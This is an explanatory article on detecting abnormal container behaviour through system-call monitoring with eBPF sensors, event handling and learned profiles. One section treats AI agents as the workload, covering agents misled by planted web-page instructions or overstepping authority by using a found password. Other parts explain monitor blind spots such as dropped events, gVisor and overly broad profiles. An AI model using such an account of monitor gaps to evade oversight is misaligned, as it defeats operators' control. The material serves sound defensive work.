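# Monitoring the system calls of containers to detect and stop abnormal behaviour

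## What system-call monitoring is and what it is for

System-call monitoring records the requests that programs make to the operating-system kernel, which controls files, network connections and processes. A monitor compares those requests with a description of how the programs should behave, and reports or blocks any that do not fit. Operators use it mostly on servers that run containers, which are groups of processes with their own view of files, network and process numbers. They can also use it on a container that runs an AI agent, which is a language model that runs shell commands, edits files and sends requests.

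People monitor programs while they run because earlier checks cannot remove every flaw. In *Runtime Security Monitoring with eBPF*, Fournier, Afchain and Baubeau point out that code review and scans of third-party libraries reduce the number of flaws that reach production but do not eliminate them, and that a known flaw can remain unpatched for weeks or months. Meanwhile, a monitor can at least report that someone is exploiting the flaw. The three work at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, but most people who have run a large service would recognise the problem.

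### One command, followed through the kernel

A program can do little on its own except calculate with the memory it already has. For anything more, it makes a system call (syscall), which is a request to the kernel to do something on its behalf. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Programmers usually make system calls through a function in a library such as glibc, which puts the arguments into the right processor registers, hands control to the kernel and translates any error number the kernel returns.

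When a user types `curl -o report.csv https://example.org/report.csv` at a shell to download a file, the shell creates a second process with the call `clone`. The new process calls `execve`, passing the path of the curl program and the words of the command line. The kernel checks that the user may run the file and replaces the shell's code in the new process with curl's. Curl then uses `openat` to open its libraries, its list of certificates and the machine's settings for looking up host names. For each file it opens, the kernel returns a small number, called a file descriptor, which later `read` and `write` calls use to refer to that file. To reach the server, curl creates a network endpoint with `socket` and calls `connect` with an address and a port. When data arrives, curl creates `report.csv`, again with `openat`, writes to it and exits. The download takes hundreds of system calls, most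 of them routine.

A monitor that kept only `execve`, `openat` and `connect` would still give a usable but incomplete account of which program started and from which parent, which files it opened, and which address it contacted. In this example, the record of `execve` contains the web address because it appears in the command line. If a Python script had fetched the same file, the record would show the server's numeric address and port but not the page requested, because the script encrypts the request before the kernel receives it. Several other calls, including `open`, `creat` and `openat2`, can also do nearly the same job as `openat`. According to *syscalls(2)*, `openat2` was added in Linux 5.6, so a list of calls to watch goes out of date as Linux adds new ones.

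Monitoring system calls reveals more about what programs do than monitoring at other levels. *Introducing Falco* (Dubois-Ferriere, 2016), which presented one of the first open-source monitors built for containers, justifies this approach on the grounds that programs use system calls to start, to read and write files, to use the network and to signal one another. A network monitor handles packets and cannot identify which process on the host sent them. A tool that periodically computes checksums of important files can detect a changed file but cannot identify the program that changed it, and it typically runs only every few hours because scanning uses a lot of resources.

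### Containers share the host's kernel

NIST (2017), the US standards institute, defines containers as operating-system virtualisation combined with application software packaging. The virtualisation lets one monitor cover many containers, and the packaging makes their behaviour predictable enough to describe.

Linux builds the virtualisation from two features, namespaces and control groups (cgroups). A namespace makes it appear to the processes inside "that they have their own isolated instance of the global resource" (*namespaces(7)*). The eight types of namespace include ones for process numbers, mounted file systems, network devices and user identities. A process can therefore be number 1 inside its container and number 48,213 on the host. Cgroups are hierarchical groups of processes whose use of memory, processor time and other resources the kernel can limit and monitor (*cgroups(7)*).

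Neither feature supplies a second kernel, so when curl runs inside a container, its `connect` call goes to the same kernel that serves the host and every other container on it. One sensor, the program that collects kernel events and links them to containers, is therefore enough for each host. Dubois-Ferriere promoted this as an advantage of Falco. An operator installs it once, without changing any container images, and it covers all the host's containers, including those that start later. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, and its programs make their calls to that system's kernel, where an ordinary sensor on the host can't observe them.

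The sensor must identify which container an event belongs to. On a host with sixty containers, an alert that a shell has started is of little use if nobody can tell which container it started in. As Fournier and colleagues explain, containers are a concept of the software above the kernel, and the kernel represents them only as namespaces and cgroups.

An April 2017 draft of NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* warns that containers are less isolated from one another than virtual machines are, because their shared kernel gives them a larger surface for attacking each other.

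### Why normal behaviour is easier to describe in a container

A baseline is a description of normal behaviour that a monitor compares a container's behaviour against. It can be a profile, which lists the allowed programs, files, network destinations and system calls, or a statistical model. A deviation is behaviour that the profile does not list or that the model scores as improbable.

Baselines are hard to maintain on an ordinary server. Red Hat, which sells a container platform, argues that operators put several applications on each virtual machine to justify running a full operating system, so the baseline has to cover everything any of those applications might do. This leads to more tuning and more false alarms. Red Hat offers no measurements to support the comparison with containers, but its reasoning is sound and relies on properties of containers that anyone can check.

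Most importantly, a container usually does one thing. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes applications split into components, each with a single well-defined function and its own container. A container's files come from an image, a package that should hold only the programs and libraries the component needs. Operators are supposed to treat a running container as immutable, so to change it they build a new image and replace the container. A program that runs in the container but was not in its image is therefore suspect in itself. NIST gives the example of a container launched as a web server that starts running a mail relay. On a traditional server, someone would have to find out whether an administrator had installed the relay.

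Much of the rest of the baseline is written down before the container starts. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many hosts, runs them in pods, its smallest unit. An object called a Deployment keeps a given number of identical pods running. The developer's specification for a pod can make its file system read-only or remove privileges, and a network policy can list the other pods and addresses the pod may reach. These declarations also make deviations easier to interpret. Red Hat observes that if a firewall blocks a container's attempt to reach the internet, there is either an intruder or a mistake in the configuration of the application or the firewall, and the operator wants to know about any of these.

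In practice, containers follow this design less strictly. Many images include a shell and a language interpreter that the application never uses, and an intruder can use these without bringing in a new program. Immutability also does not keep behaviour constant over time. Chandramouli and colleagues note that organisations which once released a new version every quarter may come to release components weekly or daily, and every release can change what is normal. Such legitimate change is called drift. A baseline that lags behind drift raises the monitor's false positive rate, which is the share of normal observations that it flags as abnormal.

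### Detection, enforcement and three sources of judgement

Detection produces an alert, whereas in enforcement the kernel refuses the operation, or a program kills the process or the whole container. By the time an alert is raised about a successful `connect` call, the program may already have sent data that can't be recalled. A false alert wastes an analyst's time, but killing a process or container by mistake takes down a working service.

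Monitors also differ in how they identify bad behaviour. One approach is to learn normal behaviour from observation, which researchers first tried on ordinary Unix programs in 1996. *Intrusion Detection System for Applications using Linux Containers* (Abed, Clancy and Levy, 2016) applies this approach to containers. The system records which system calls a container makes under a harmless workload and how often they occur close together, and later counts the combinations it has not recorded before. It does not need to be configured for a particular application, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a new feature from a new attack.

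Written rules start instead from a person's knowledge of what intruders do. Dubois-Ferriere gives one rule that alerts when a shell runs in any container, and another that alerts when the MySQL database server starts a new process more than five seconds after its own start. MySQL should have no reason to do this, and a new process at that point often follows a successful attack through a database query. A third rule covers network connections from programs such as `ls`, which lists files and has no reason to use the network. He calls this behavioural monitoring because the rules describe what an attacker does after getting in by whatever route, whereas signatures list each known exploit. Rules and baselines overlap, since the MySQL rule depends on its author knowing what MySQL normally does.

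Fixed limits require no judgement at run time. Seccomp, a filter in the Linux kernel, allows, logs or refuses a system call, or kills the caller, depending on which call it is. *Rule-based Security Monitoring of Containerized Workloads* gives the example of forbidding `chown`, after which nothing in the container can change the ownership of a file. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend a list of allowed calls for each container, suited to its application, and a list of prohibited ones that includes loading kernel modules, rebooting the host and mounting file systems. The filter is predictable and uses little compute, but it is coarse. It cannot permit `openat` for one file and forbid it for another, because it receives only the memory address where the file's name is stored. The default profiles are also loose because they have to suit almost every container, and tightening them requires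 detailed knowledge of the particular container.

Five open-source tools come up repeatedly in this field. Several rely on eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel.

- Falco checks kernel events against rules and, according to The Falco Project, can forward its alerts to other components that take action.
- Tetragon, part of the Cilium networking project, uses eBPF both to observe events and to filter or block them inside the kernel.
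- Tracee, from the company Aqua Security, uses eBPF to record events and match them against patterns of suspicious behaviour.
- KubeArmor turns policies about programs, files and network use into restrictions at LSM hooks, the points in the kernel where a security module may refuse an operation before it takes effect.
- Kubescape scans Kubernetes configurations for weaknesses and can also learn a profile for each workload and alert on departures from it.

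### An AI agent as the workload

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model outputs tool calls, which are requests for actions, and software called a harness passes them to the computer and returns the results. If the model requests a run of a project's tests, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python opens the source files and perhaps contacts a package server. The harness then sends the printed output back to the model, which produces its next request. The model often runs on a provider's machines, and in that case the host's kernel handles only an encrypted connection to it. Everything the tool calls start on the host still goes through system calls, like any other program's work.

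A command produces the same system calls whether a developer, an intruder or an agent typed it, as with the three that matter in the curl example. The rule against shells in containers would raise an alert at an agent's first tool call, which is why baselines fit agents poorly.

The threat model (what may go wrong and what the defender relies on) has to cover attackers, misled agents and agents that overstep their authority. An attacker may compromise the workload through a flaw in its software or a malicious package, then run their own code there. NIST expects such an attacker to map neighbouring systems, seek higher privileges or use the container against others. An agent may be misled by text it reads, such as instructions planted in a web page. Even without an attacker, an agent working on a legitimate task may take an unauthorised step, such as using a password it found in a configuration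 file to get past an error. An agent that is misled or oversteps its authority needs only the programs already in the image, so a check for unfamiliar programs will not detect it.

The defender assumes that the kernel, the sensor and the people who administer the host can be trusted, but this assumption can fail. Abed and colleagues list attacks by a container on the host's kernel among the dangers their monitor should address, and a monitor may well record the calls that lead up to such an attack. Once the attack succeeds, though, the attacker can tamper with the records. Limiting the damage then depends on other measures, such as NIST's advice to group containers by sensitivity and never run containers of different sensitivity on the same kernel.

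The small system that Abed and colleagues built shows the steps of building a monitor in order. They collected calls by attaching a tracing program to each new container as it started. They described normal behaviour by running a MySQL database under an artificial load and storing the patterns of calls it produced. They then had to set a threshold for how many unfamiliar patterns within a stretch of activity should count as an attack. The choice mattered because queries meant to slow the database down produced 37 unfamiliar patterns on average, while an attempt to extract everything in it produced about 42,000. When it detected an attack, the system only sent a signal. An operator who wants to stop attacks must also decide whether to refuse the single call, kill the process that made it or terminate the container.

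## Collecting system calls and linking them to containers

Abed and colleagues collected system calls with a tracing program, which suits a laboratory better than a production server. Such tracers use ptrace, a Linux interface that stops the traced program at every system call and, as Fournier and colleagues point out, doubles the number of context switches. Current sensors instead run a small eBPF program inside the kernel, at a point that the monitored program's requests must pass through. That point determines what the sensor can record and whether the eBPF program runs before or after the operation.

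### Where a sensor can attach

Sensors usually collect system calls at tracepoints, which are markers that kernel developers maintain in the source code so that tools can attach to them. Every system call passes one tracepoint as it enters the kernel and another as it leaves. The entry event contains the call's number and raw arguments. The exit event also contains the return value, so the sensor can record whether the call succeeded, but by then it is too late to prevent the call. In a sample of measurements published by Falco, the program at the entry tracepoint took 194 nanoseconds on average and the one at the exit tracepoint took 205, for a total of about 0.4 microseconds per system call.

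The raw arguments of a system call don't reliably show which file a program is opening. When a program calls `openat`, it passes the address in its own memory where the file's name is stored, and the name may be relative, such as `../../shadow`. To identify the file, the sensor must track every process's working directory, along with links and mounted file systems. Another thread of the same program can also change the name after the sensor reads it but before the kernel does. Sometimes the sensor can't read the name, because eBPF programs are not allowed to load a page of memory from disk. Fournier and colleagues conclude that a sensor should not rely on the program's memory at this level. They also warn about rarely used interfaces such as io_uring, which separates naming a file from opening it, so a sensor that watches only the familiar calls misses this activity.

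A kernel function probe (kprobe) avoids several of these problems by attaching to the entry or return of a function deeper in the kernel. Datadog's sensor attaches to file-system code, which runs after the kernel has worked out which file a name refers to, so the event can contain the file's absolute path, owner and mount point. The sensor can also record whether a program about to run came from the container's image or appeared later, because the container's file system keeps changes in a separate layer. Operators need this information to apply the rule that a program missing from the image is suspect.

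The main difficulty with kprobes is maintaining them, because kernel functions and data structures change between versions. A probe attached to the wrong place records wrong data or none. A technique called CO-RE (Compile Once – Run Everywhere) corrects for fields that have moved within a structure, but it doesn't help when a function has been removed. Fournier and colleagues describe checking each kernel version and distribution they support as a "long and painful process". Their software also confirms at startup that the important probes have attached.

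LSM hooks run just before the kernel uses a file, socket or process. The event contains the kernel's own object, and Lim, Stelea and colleagues explain in *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* that this object can't change while the hook runs. Every way of accessing a file passes through its hook, so a new system call doesn't create a new gap. Because the event arrives before the operation, a program at an LSM hook can also block the operation, but the event doesn't contain the outcome. The hooks are also fairly stable. Lim and colleagues counted 236 of them in Linux 5.12, and each release from 5.4 to 5.12 changed at most five.

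The time spent on LSM hooks depends on the operation. Opening a file calls at least one hook for the file and one for each directory in its path, so a file five directories down triggers six or more. If each call takes time *C*, opening a file at depth *N* takes *C*(*N* + 1). Lim and colleagues say that a hook that takes ten times as long makes the whole operation take a hundred times as long at depth ten, but by their formula the ratio stays at ten. They found that calling an empty eBPF program at a hook took about ten times as long as calling a function built into the kernel. This overhead is small compared with that of the security module SELinux, which took 2,000 times as long as the built-in call to decide whether a program may create a socket.

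Seccomp can also report system calls through user notification. A filter suspends the calling thread and passes the request to a supervising process, which decides how the kernel should answer. The notification arrives before the operation and contains the process ID, the system call number and the raw arguments. To read a file name, the supervisor has to look in the caller's memory, where the name can still change. Each call waits for the supervisor's reply, so this works for rare requests such as mounting a file system but would be far too slow for every `read`.

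### One event, from the kernel to the pod

Suppose somebody runs the curl command from the previous section in a container. The sensor already loaded its eBPF programs into the kernel when it started. The kernel's verifier checked that each program would finish and access only permitted memory. The kernel then compiled the programs to machine code and attached one to the end of `execve`.

The sensor's program runs once `execve` has replaced the shell's code with curl's. If it ran at the start of the call, the event would describe the shell, because the process would still be a copy of the shell. The event could also record the wrong user, since some programs run with their owner's privileges instead of the caller's.

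The eBPF program records the path, the command line, the process ID, the parent's process ID, the user and the start time in the event. It also gets the ID of the process's cgroup from the kernel. The event does not yet include a container or pod name.

Next, the program writes the event to a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that it shares with a process outside the kernel. The kernel adds events in order and that process reads them in the same order, each returning to the start of the block when it reaches the end. In Falco, one library takes the events out of the buffer and a second adds the missing details. The sensor matches the cgroup with a container it learned about from the container runtime, the software that starts containers. It then adds the names of the container, image and pod before comparing the event with its rules.

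An example event in Tetragon's *Process lifecycle* describes the program `/usr/bin/whoami` with the argument `--version`, running as user 0 in the directory `/`, in a container named `spaceship` in the pod `xwing`. It also includes the image's name and checksum, and an identifier that encodes the host's name, a start time in nanoseconds and the process number. The process number alone would not uniquely identify a process, because Linux reuses the numbers of processes that have exited.

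Matching events with containers is the fragile step, because it depends on software that the sensor's developers don't control. Falco's developers reworked this part in version 0.41.0 to deal with missing container details. Falco 0.44.0 fixed a bug that made the sensor crash and restart repeatedly on hosts with version 2.3.0 of containerd, a widely used runtime, which had stopped supplying a field in the expected form. The same release dropped fields about a container's health checks, two of which had not worked on runtimes other than Docker for more than six years. Apparently nobody had noticed, and none of Falco's official rules used them.

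Lim and colleagues avoided the matching step by extending the kernel so that an eBPF program can attach to an LSM hook for a single cgroup. Their system, saBPF, starts from the calling process's cgroup and works up through its parent cgroups, running any programs attached to them. A program attached to a pod's cgroup therefore receives only that pod's events. Other pods on the host are barely slowed, and each can have its own monitor. This flexibility adds overhead, as calling an empty saBPF program takes about fifteen times as long as calling a built-in function, compared with ten times for an ordinary eBPF program at the same hook.

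### Short-lived processes and their ancestors

Older sensors recorded less in each event and looked up the rest afterwards in `/proc`, a set of files where Linux publishes information about running processes. This fails for processes that exit quickly. A command such as `whoami` can finish in a few milliseconds, and its `/proc` entry is gone before the sensor can read the cgroup that identifies the container.

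Information about a process's ancestry disappears even sooner. Suppose a web server starts a shell, and the shell starts curl in the background and exits. Linux then makes process number 1 curl's parent. A sensor that reads `/proc` after that finds curl running under process 1, with nothing linking it to the web server. That link is what an investigator most needs, because the intruder probably got in through the web server.

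The sensor therefore has to record each fork and exec as it happens and keep its own process tree. The fork event links the new process to its parent, and the exec event gives the name of the program it then runs. With exec events alone, the tree would lack forked processes that keep running their parent's program, as the workers of many web servers do. The sensor must also keep dead processes in the tree while their descendants are running. Datadog's sensor does this, so a single rule can raise an alert about any shell descended from the web server, however many processes come between them.

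To keep this tree, the sensor has to collect more calls. In an example from Falco's troubleshooting guide, a rule needs only `execve` and `execveat`, but Falco adds sixteen more events to support it, including forks, exits, and changes of user and working directory. If one of those events is missing, the tree has a gap that affects everything below it. Earlier versions of Falco filled such gaps by reading `/proc`. Version 0.44.0, released in May 2026, can also get the current processes and open files directly from the kernel, which is faster. Neither method recovers information about a process that has already exited.

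### Event volume and lost events

Falco's sample measurements come from a server with 96 processors. Its programs had run about 1,868 billion times, once at the entry and once at the exit of each of about 934 billion system calls, but had sent only 48.5 billion events to the process outside the kernel. They had thus filtered out nearly all events in the kernel, but the rest still came to around 93,500 per second, or just under 1,000 for each processor.

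The simplest filter leaves out whole kinds of system call. By default, Tetragon reports only when programs start and exit, and operators add other events as they need them. Filtering by content takes more work. Datadog's sensor derives filters from its rules, so that if the only rule about files concerns `/etc/passwd`, the kernel discards events about files with any other name. While running, the sensor also learns which files no rule could match. If all the rules concern `/etc`, it can ignore a file in `/tmp`. Because someone could later move the file, the sensor lets some of these learned exceptions expire and cancels others when a program renames or deletes the file.

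Filtering only in the kernel has two drawbacks. Falco's developers point out that a slow filter there slows the monitored application, because the eBPF program runs as part of the application's own request. The program also has only the arguments of the current call and can't easily relate them to earlier events. A filter on the sensor's output is easier to write but runs after the sensor has done most of the work. Tetragon, for example, can restrict the events it exports to certain pods. It can also limit how many events each cgroup may produce per second, though this limit is off by default. The limit keeps one busy container from flooding the sensor but can leave the record of that container incomplete.

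Falco made a larger saving in version 0.42.0. It used to send an event at the start and end of each system call, but now sends only the one at the end, which nearly halves the number of events. Falco still reads data at the start of a few calls, because the program may have changed the file name in its memory by the end. The developers claim that applications run up to 20% faster and that Falco uses up to 30% less processor time, though they don't describe the tests behind these figures. The change also accidentally made Falco lose the path that a program passes to `execve`, which can differ from the file that actually runs if the path is a symbolic link. Version 0.43.0 restored it.

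If events arrive faster than the sensor reads them, the ring buffer fills up and the kernel discards new ones. Falco gives each processor a buffer of 8 MB by default, and operators can choose any size from 1 to 512 MB. The time before the first loss is

seconds = buffer size ÷ (event size × (arrival rate − reading rate)).

For example, a sensor on a host with 16 processors might be able to read 100,000 events per second, or 6,250 from each buffer, with each event taking up 200 bytes. On an ordinary day each processor produces 1,000 events per second and the buffers stay almost empty. If a large software build raises the rate to 10,000, each buffer gains 3,750 events, or 750,000 bytes, per second and fills up in about 11 seconds. From then on the sensor loses 37.5% of all events. Buffers of 64 MB would last 85 seconds but take up 1 GB of the host's memory. Bigger buffers help with short bursts,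 but they only delay the loss if the build lasts an hour.

Event rates vary widely between real hosts. Falco's developers have collected figures from users, which they ask readers to take "with a grain of salt". Fewer than 1,000 events per second per processor usually cause no trouble, while above 3,000 the sensor may struggle to keep up. The highest reported rate was over 164,000 per processor, on a machine with 128 processors. At 200 bytes per event, that would fill an 8 MB buffer in a quarter of a second if Falco stopped reading from it. Falco struggles partly because it processes its main stream of events in a single thread, however many processors the host has. Version 0.44.0 prepares for using several threads but does not yet do so.

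The developers regard average losses of 1–2% on the busiest servers as acceptable. That may be reasonable for a count of file accesses, but the losses come in bursts when the host is unusually busy, and a single lost `execve` can be the one event that mattered. Falco counts losses separately for several groups of calls, such as forks, program starts and connections, so an operator can tell what kind of event is missing. Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events* describes how to make Falco ignore a loss, log it, raise an alert or shut down. Alerting seems the sensible choice for anyone who uses the record to judge behaviour, because a quiet period in the log may mean only that the buffer was full.

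### How much monitoring slows a system down

Monitoring uses processor time in two places, inside the monitored program's system calls and in the process that reads the events. Falco's sample allows a rough estimate of the first. If the event rate was constant, the totals cover about six days, during which the two tracepoint programs used roughly 0.75% of the server's processor time. An application that makes many system calls would lose a larger share of its processor time than this average.

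Lim and colleagues measured the slowdown on a desktop-class machine running Linux 5.11, with and without ProvBPF, a recorder built on saBPF that logs how information flows between processes and files. Opening and closing a file took 2.62 microseconds instead of 1.80, an increase of 46%, and small writes took 53% longer. Creating a process took only 8% longer because it is already slow. Whole applications slowed down much less than individual calls, since they spend most of their time on other work. Compiling the Linux kernel took 5% longer, and the Apache web server handled 8% fewer requests per second. The largest slowdown among these workloads was 16%, in a benchmark that creates and changes many small files.

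ProvBPF records more than most security sensors, so its overhead is probably towards the high end for a well-designed sensor. CamFlow, an older recorder, captured the same information but checked its settings at every event, whereas ProvBPF leaves out unneeded code at compile time. CamFlow reduced Apache's throughput by 27%, so the way a sensor filters can affect overhead more than the amount it records.

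*Comparative Analysis of eBPF-Based Runtime Security Monitoring Tools* (Syairozi and Arizal, 2025) compares Falco, Tetragon and Tracee, three tools that operators actually install. Each tool ran on its own Kubernetes cluster. The three clusters were identical, each with three hosts that had two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. Syairozi and Arizal ran three simulated attacks 20 times each on every cluster: a container escape with `nsenter`, a denial of service with the load generator `stress-ng`, and cryptocurrency mining with `xmrig`.

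| Syairozi and Arizal's measurements | Falco | Tetragon | Tracee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to detect container escape | 1.19 s | 1.18 s | 1.21 s |
| Mean time to detect denial of service | 1.12 s | 1.25 s | 1.62 s |
| Mean time to detect cryptomining | 1.14 s | 0.42 s | 1.12 s |
| Processor use when idle (thousandths of a core) | 431.5 | 6.5 | 91.6 |
| Processor use during attacks (thousandths of a core) | 433.5 | 6.9 | 93.7 |
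| Memory when idle | 397 MB | 635 MB | 573 MB |
| Memory during attacks | 392 MB | 642 MB | 570 MB |

All three tools detected every attack and raised no false alarms. I would not read much into this because the test was easy.

Each attack used a well-known program, which a tool can recognise by name as soon as it starts. Running the same command 20 times tests whether detection is repeatable, but does not measure how much a tool would miss. The false alarm figure is even less informative, because Syairozi and Arizal describe no ordinary workload that could have set off an alarm.

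The differences in speed are also hard to interpret. Syairozi and Arizal attribute Tetragon's lead to its filtering inside the kernel, but that would not explain why it was slower than Falco at detecting the denial of service. They launched the attacks over the network from another machine, so part of each delay may not come from the sensors. Falco used more than sixty times as much processor time as Tetragon, a gap too large to dismiss. Some of it may come from the default settings, under which Tetragon reports only program starts and exits. The comparison did not measure how much the tools slowed down applications, which is often what operators most want to know.

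### Containers that do not use the host's kernel

These methods work only if a container's system calls reach the host's kernel. Some operators prevent this to isolate their containers more strongly. They can use gVisor, which acts as a kernel for the container but runs as an ordinary process on the host. When curl calls `openat` under gVisor, gVisor handles the request and makes system calls to the host only for what it can't do itself. A sensor on the host then records gVisor's calls, which reveal little about which program in the container requested what.

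gVisor can report the container's calls itself, both as they begin and as they end. This puts the observation point in the right place again, though gVisor has to spend time encoding and sending each event. Falco used to accept these reports, and Sysdig, which sells security software based on Falco, promoted it as the first security tool to monitor gVisor. But gVisor did not supply everything that Falco's events require, and few people seem to have used the feature. Falco's developers deprecated it in version 0.43.0, which Falco released in January 2026, and removed it in May. Anyone who wants to monitor gVisor containers now needs another program to receive the reports, or an older version of Falco.

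Small virtual machines, such as those from Kata Containers and Firecracker, give each container or pod a real Linux kernel of its own. From the host, the machine looks like a single process that runs a virtual processor and reads and writes a disk and a network interface. The host can still record which addresses the machine contacts and how much data it sends, but not which program inside it is responsible.

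For the rest, the operator has to put a sensor inside the virtual machine. There it can use the same tracepoints and hooks as on any Linux system if the guest's kernel includes the eBPF features it needs, which a kernel stripped down for fast startup may not. A host with sixty virtual machines then needs sixty sensors instead of one, each with its own buffers. At the memory use that Syairozi and Arizal measured, a sensor could take up more of a small machine's memory than the application does. An intruder who gains control of the guest's kernel can also switch off the sensor, so the sensor should send events out of the machine as soon as it records them.

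## Recording a profile of what a container may do

Once a sensor has linked events to containers, the operator needs a baseline to compare them with. The most common baseline is an allowlist. The monitor records what a container does for a set time and afterwards raises an alert about anything else. SiliconANGLE's *Sysdig adds machine learning-based runtime profiling to improve Kubernetes monitoring* (2019) describes a commercial product that built such profiles from the file activity, network behaviour and system calls of each container image. Statistical models can find subtler deviations, but anyone who can read a list of programs and files can check an allowlist and see why an alert occurred.

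### How Kubescape builds a profile

iximiuz Labs' *An eBPF Adventure*, a hands-on lesson, follows an event through the code of Kubescape's node agent, a sensor that runs on every host in the cluster. During the learning period, the agent records each new kind of behaviour in an ApplicationProfile object, which Kubernetes stores alongside the workload's other settings. The profile lists the container's programs and their arguments, the files it opened and how it opened them, its system calls, the web addresses it serves or requests, and Linux capabilities, which are separate portions of the administrator's powers. A second object lists the domain names, addresses and ports that the container contacts.

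Repeated behaviour doesn't lengthen the list. If a container starts the same program a thousand times, the profile has one entry for it. If the container opens a file first for reading and later for writing, the agent merges the two operations into one entry that allows both.

Here is an invented and simplified profile for a small web service that makes thumbnails of photographs:

```yaml
container: thumbs
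programs:
  - python3 /app/server.py
  - convert *
files:
  - /app/*                     read
  - /etc/resolv.conf           read
  - /var/cache/thumbs/⋯        read, write
destinations:
  - photos.example.internal    TCP 443
syscalls: [accept4, clone, close, connect, execve, openat, read, socket, write, ...]
```

In a file path, `⋯` stands for exactly one name and `*` for any number of further directories and names. A `*` after `convert` allows any arguments.

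Suppose the service now creates `/var/cache/thumbs/98113.png`. The file name is new, but it matches the third file entry, so the monitor raises no alert. Later python3 starts `/bin/sh`. No shell is on the list, so the monitor raises an alert, and the operator should investigate because this service has no reason to start one. On Sunday night a clean-up job runs `find` to delete old thumbnails. This also raises an alert, but only because the learning period ran from Tuesday to Wednesday and missed the job.

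A single deviation often produces several alerts. In the lesson from iximiuz Labs, someone makes a deliberately weakened Redis database run `id`, which prints the current user. The agent raised two alerts about unexpected programs, `sh` and `id`, and at least eight about system calls that the database had not made during learning, such as `vfork` and `wait4`. The system call alerts arrived about 21 seconds later and named the database's main process instead of the shell. The program alerts were far more useful because they included the full command and its ancestor processes.

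### Generalising file paths

Without patterns, file lists would keep growing. Linux gives every process a directory under `/proc` named after its process ID, so a program may read `/proc/4182/stat` today and `/proc/5077/stat` tomorrow. When Kubescape saves a profile, it arranges the paths in a tree and counts the different names inside each directory. If the count exceeds a threshold, it replaces the names with `⋯`, giving `/proc/⋯/stat`. It merges two adjacent `⋯` symbols into `*`.

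iximiuz Labs lists a threshold of 50 for most directories. The threshold is higher for `/etc`, at 100, because individual configuration files matter there. It is lower for `/opt` (5), `/var/run` (3) and `/app` (1). A threshold of 1 produces `*`, as in the thumbnail profile.

Every pattern also allows files that the container never opened. If the thumbnail service has its database password in `/app/secrets.ini`, an intruder who controls the python3 process can read that file without deviating from the profile. The only file entry in one of the lesson's profiles is `/*` with every kind of access, so no file operation could deviate from it. An operator who judges a profile only by its length might think this one is strict.

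Settings outside the profile can also widen what it allows. An example configuration in ARMO's *Threat Detection*, the documentation of a commercial product built on Kubescape, makes the rule about unexpected files ignore everything under `/tmp` and `/proc`. This avoids a lot of noise because both directories change constantly, but an intruder can usually write to `/tmp`. Other rules therefore have to cover it, such as one that detects programs that were not in the image.

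### How long to learn

Vendors' documented learning periods range from an hour to a month. The table compares ARMO with the Kubernetes platform Deckhouse, Check Point's *Kubernetes Runtime Protection*, and Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious process execution in a privileged container* (2026), which covers a single type of alert.

| Documentation | Learning period | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|
| ARMO | At most 24 hours by default | Files, network connections, system calls and more |
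| Check Point | 24 hours by default | Programs and network activity |
| Palo Alto Networks | 30 days | Programs started in privileged pods |
| Deckhouse | 1 hour in its example; 24 hours suggested if behaviour varies over the day | Application behaviour and network connections |

The documentation is inconsistent about how long Kubescape's agent records by default. Kubescape's *NodeAgent* (2026) gives about two minutes, whereas ARMO gives 24 hours, as does Rapid7's *Deploy and manage Kubernetes cluster sensors*, for a product that uses the same agent settings. Two minutes is enough for a demonstration, but in production it would miss almost everything after startup. Anyone installing the agent should check the configured value.

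A little arithmetic shows how much a day can miss. Suppose an application handles some kind of failure at random, on average once every *D* days in each pod, and the monitor observes *n* identical pods for *L* days. If the failures are independent, the probability of recording at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−nL/D).

If a failure happens on average once every 30 days in each pod, observing one pod for 24 hours gives a 3% chance of recording it. Observing ten pods for 24 hours raises the chance to 28%, and observing one pod for 30 days raises it to 63%. More pods don't raise the chance of recording scheduled work. A 24-hour period starting on a random day has a one in seven chance of including a weekly job.

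Longer learning, however, delays detection. ARMO's product starts comparing events with the profile only when learning ends, and creates a new profile when a new version of the image arrives. If learning takes 24 hours and a team releases a version every week, the monitor has no finished profile for a seventh of the time, and with daily releases it never has one. Operators can shorten the period for individual pods with a label, which ARMO sets to five minutes in its example for a MySQL database. That might be enough if the team runs a good set of tests in those five minutes, but otherwise it will cause false alarms.

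Palo Alto Networks uses a rolling window rather than a learning period with a fixed end, and raises an alert when a program starts for the first time in 30 days. The window adapts as behaviour drifts, but older activity drops out of it, so a job that runs on the first of each month can count as new again after any month with 31 days. The company rates the alert as informational, which seems right because ordinary maintenance will trigger it.

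### What the profile should belong to

A profile for each pod would be the most specific, but Kubernetes replaces pods often, and each new pod's profile would have to be recorded from scratch. A profile for each image lasts longer and combines observations from every host. However, two teams may use the same Python image, one for a web server and the other for a nightly report job. Their shared profile would then allow the web server to do everything the report job does.

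Kubescape attaches its learned profiles to the workload. In the Redis alerts, the profile is named after a ReplicaSet, the object that runs one version of a Deployment's pods. Identical pods therefore share a profile. The profile has a separate list for each container in the pod, so the database isn't allowed extra behaviour just because a helper needs it to forward logs. This seems the best default for ordinary services, but it assumes that identical pods do similar work, which isn't true of many pods that run AI agents.

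Even programs with the same purpose need separate profiles. iximiuz Labs' *Software Bill of Behaviour for CNCF projects* compares profiles of Redis and KeyDB, two databases that do nearly the same job. The profiles differ in program paths, arguments and capabilities. For example, the Redis profile includes the capability to change file ownership, which KeyDB's lacks. The lesson concludes that nobody can work out a profile from an application's design alone without running the application.

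### Covering rare but normal work

Deckhouse advises operators to review generated profiles, because they may omit system calls from code that rarely runs, and to test them under a representative load before enforcing them. The most direct way to capture those calls is to trigger rare events during the learning period. For a database, that means running a backup and restoring it, stopping one of the copies so that another takes over, renewing certificates, rotating logs and filling a test disk. Teams that already rehearse failures can do this with little extra work.

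Operators can also move scheduled work into its own container. If the thumbnail service's clean-up job runs in a separate pod, only that pod's profile needs to contain `find`. The service's profile can then stay short, and an alert about `find` there is worth investigating. A short-lived pod may need a shorter learning period, since recording for a full day adds little to the profile of a ten-minute job.

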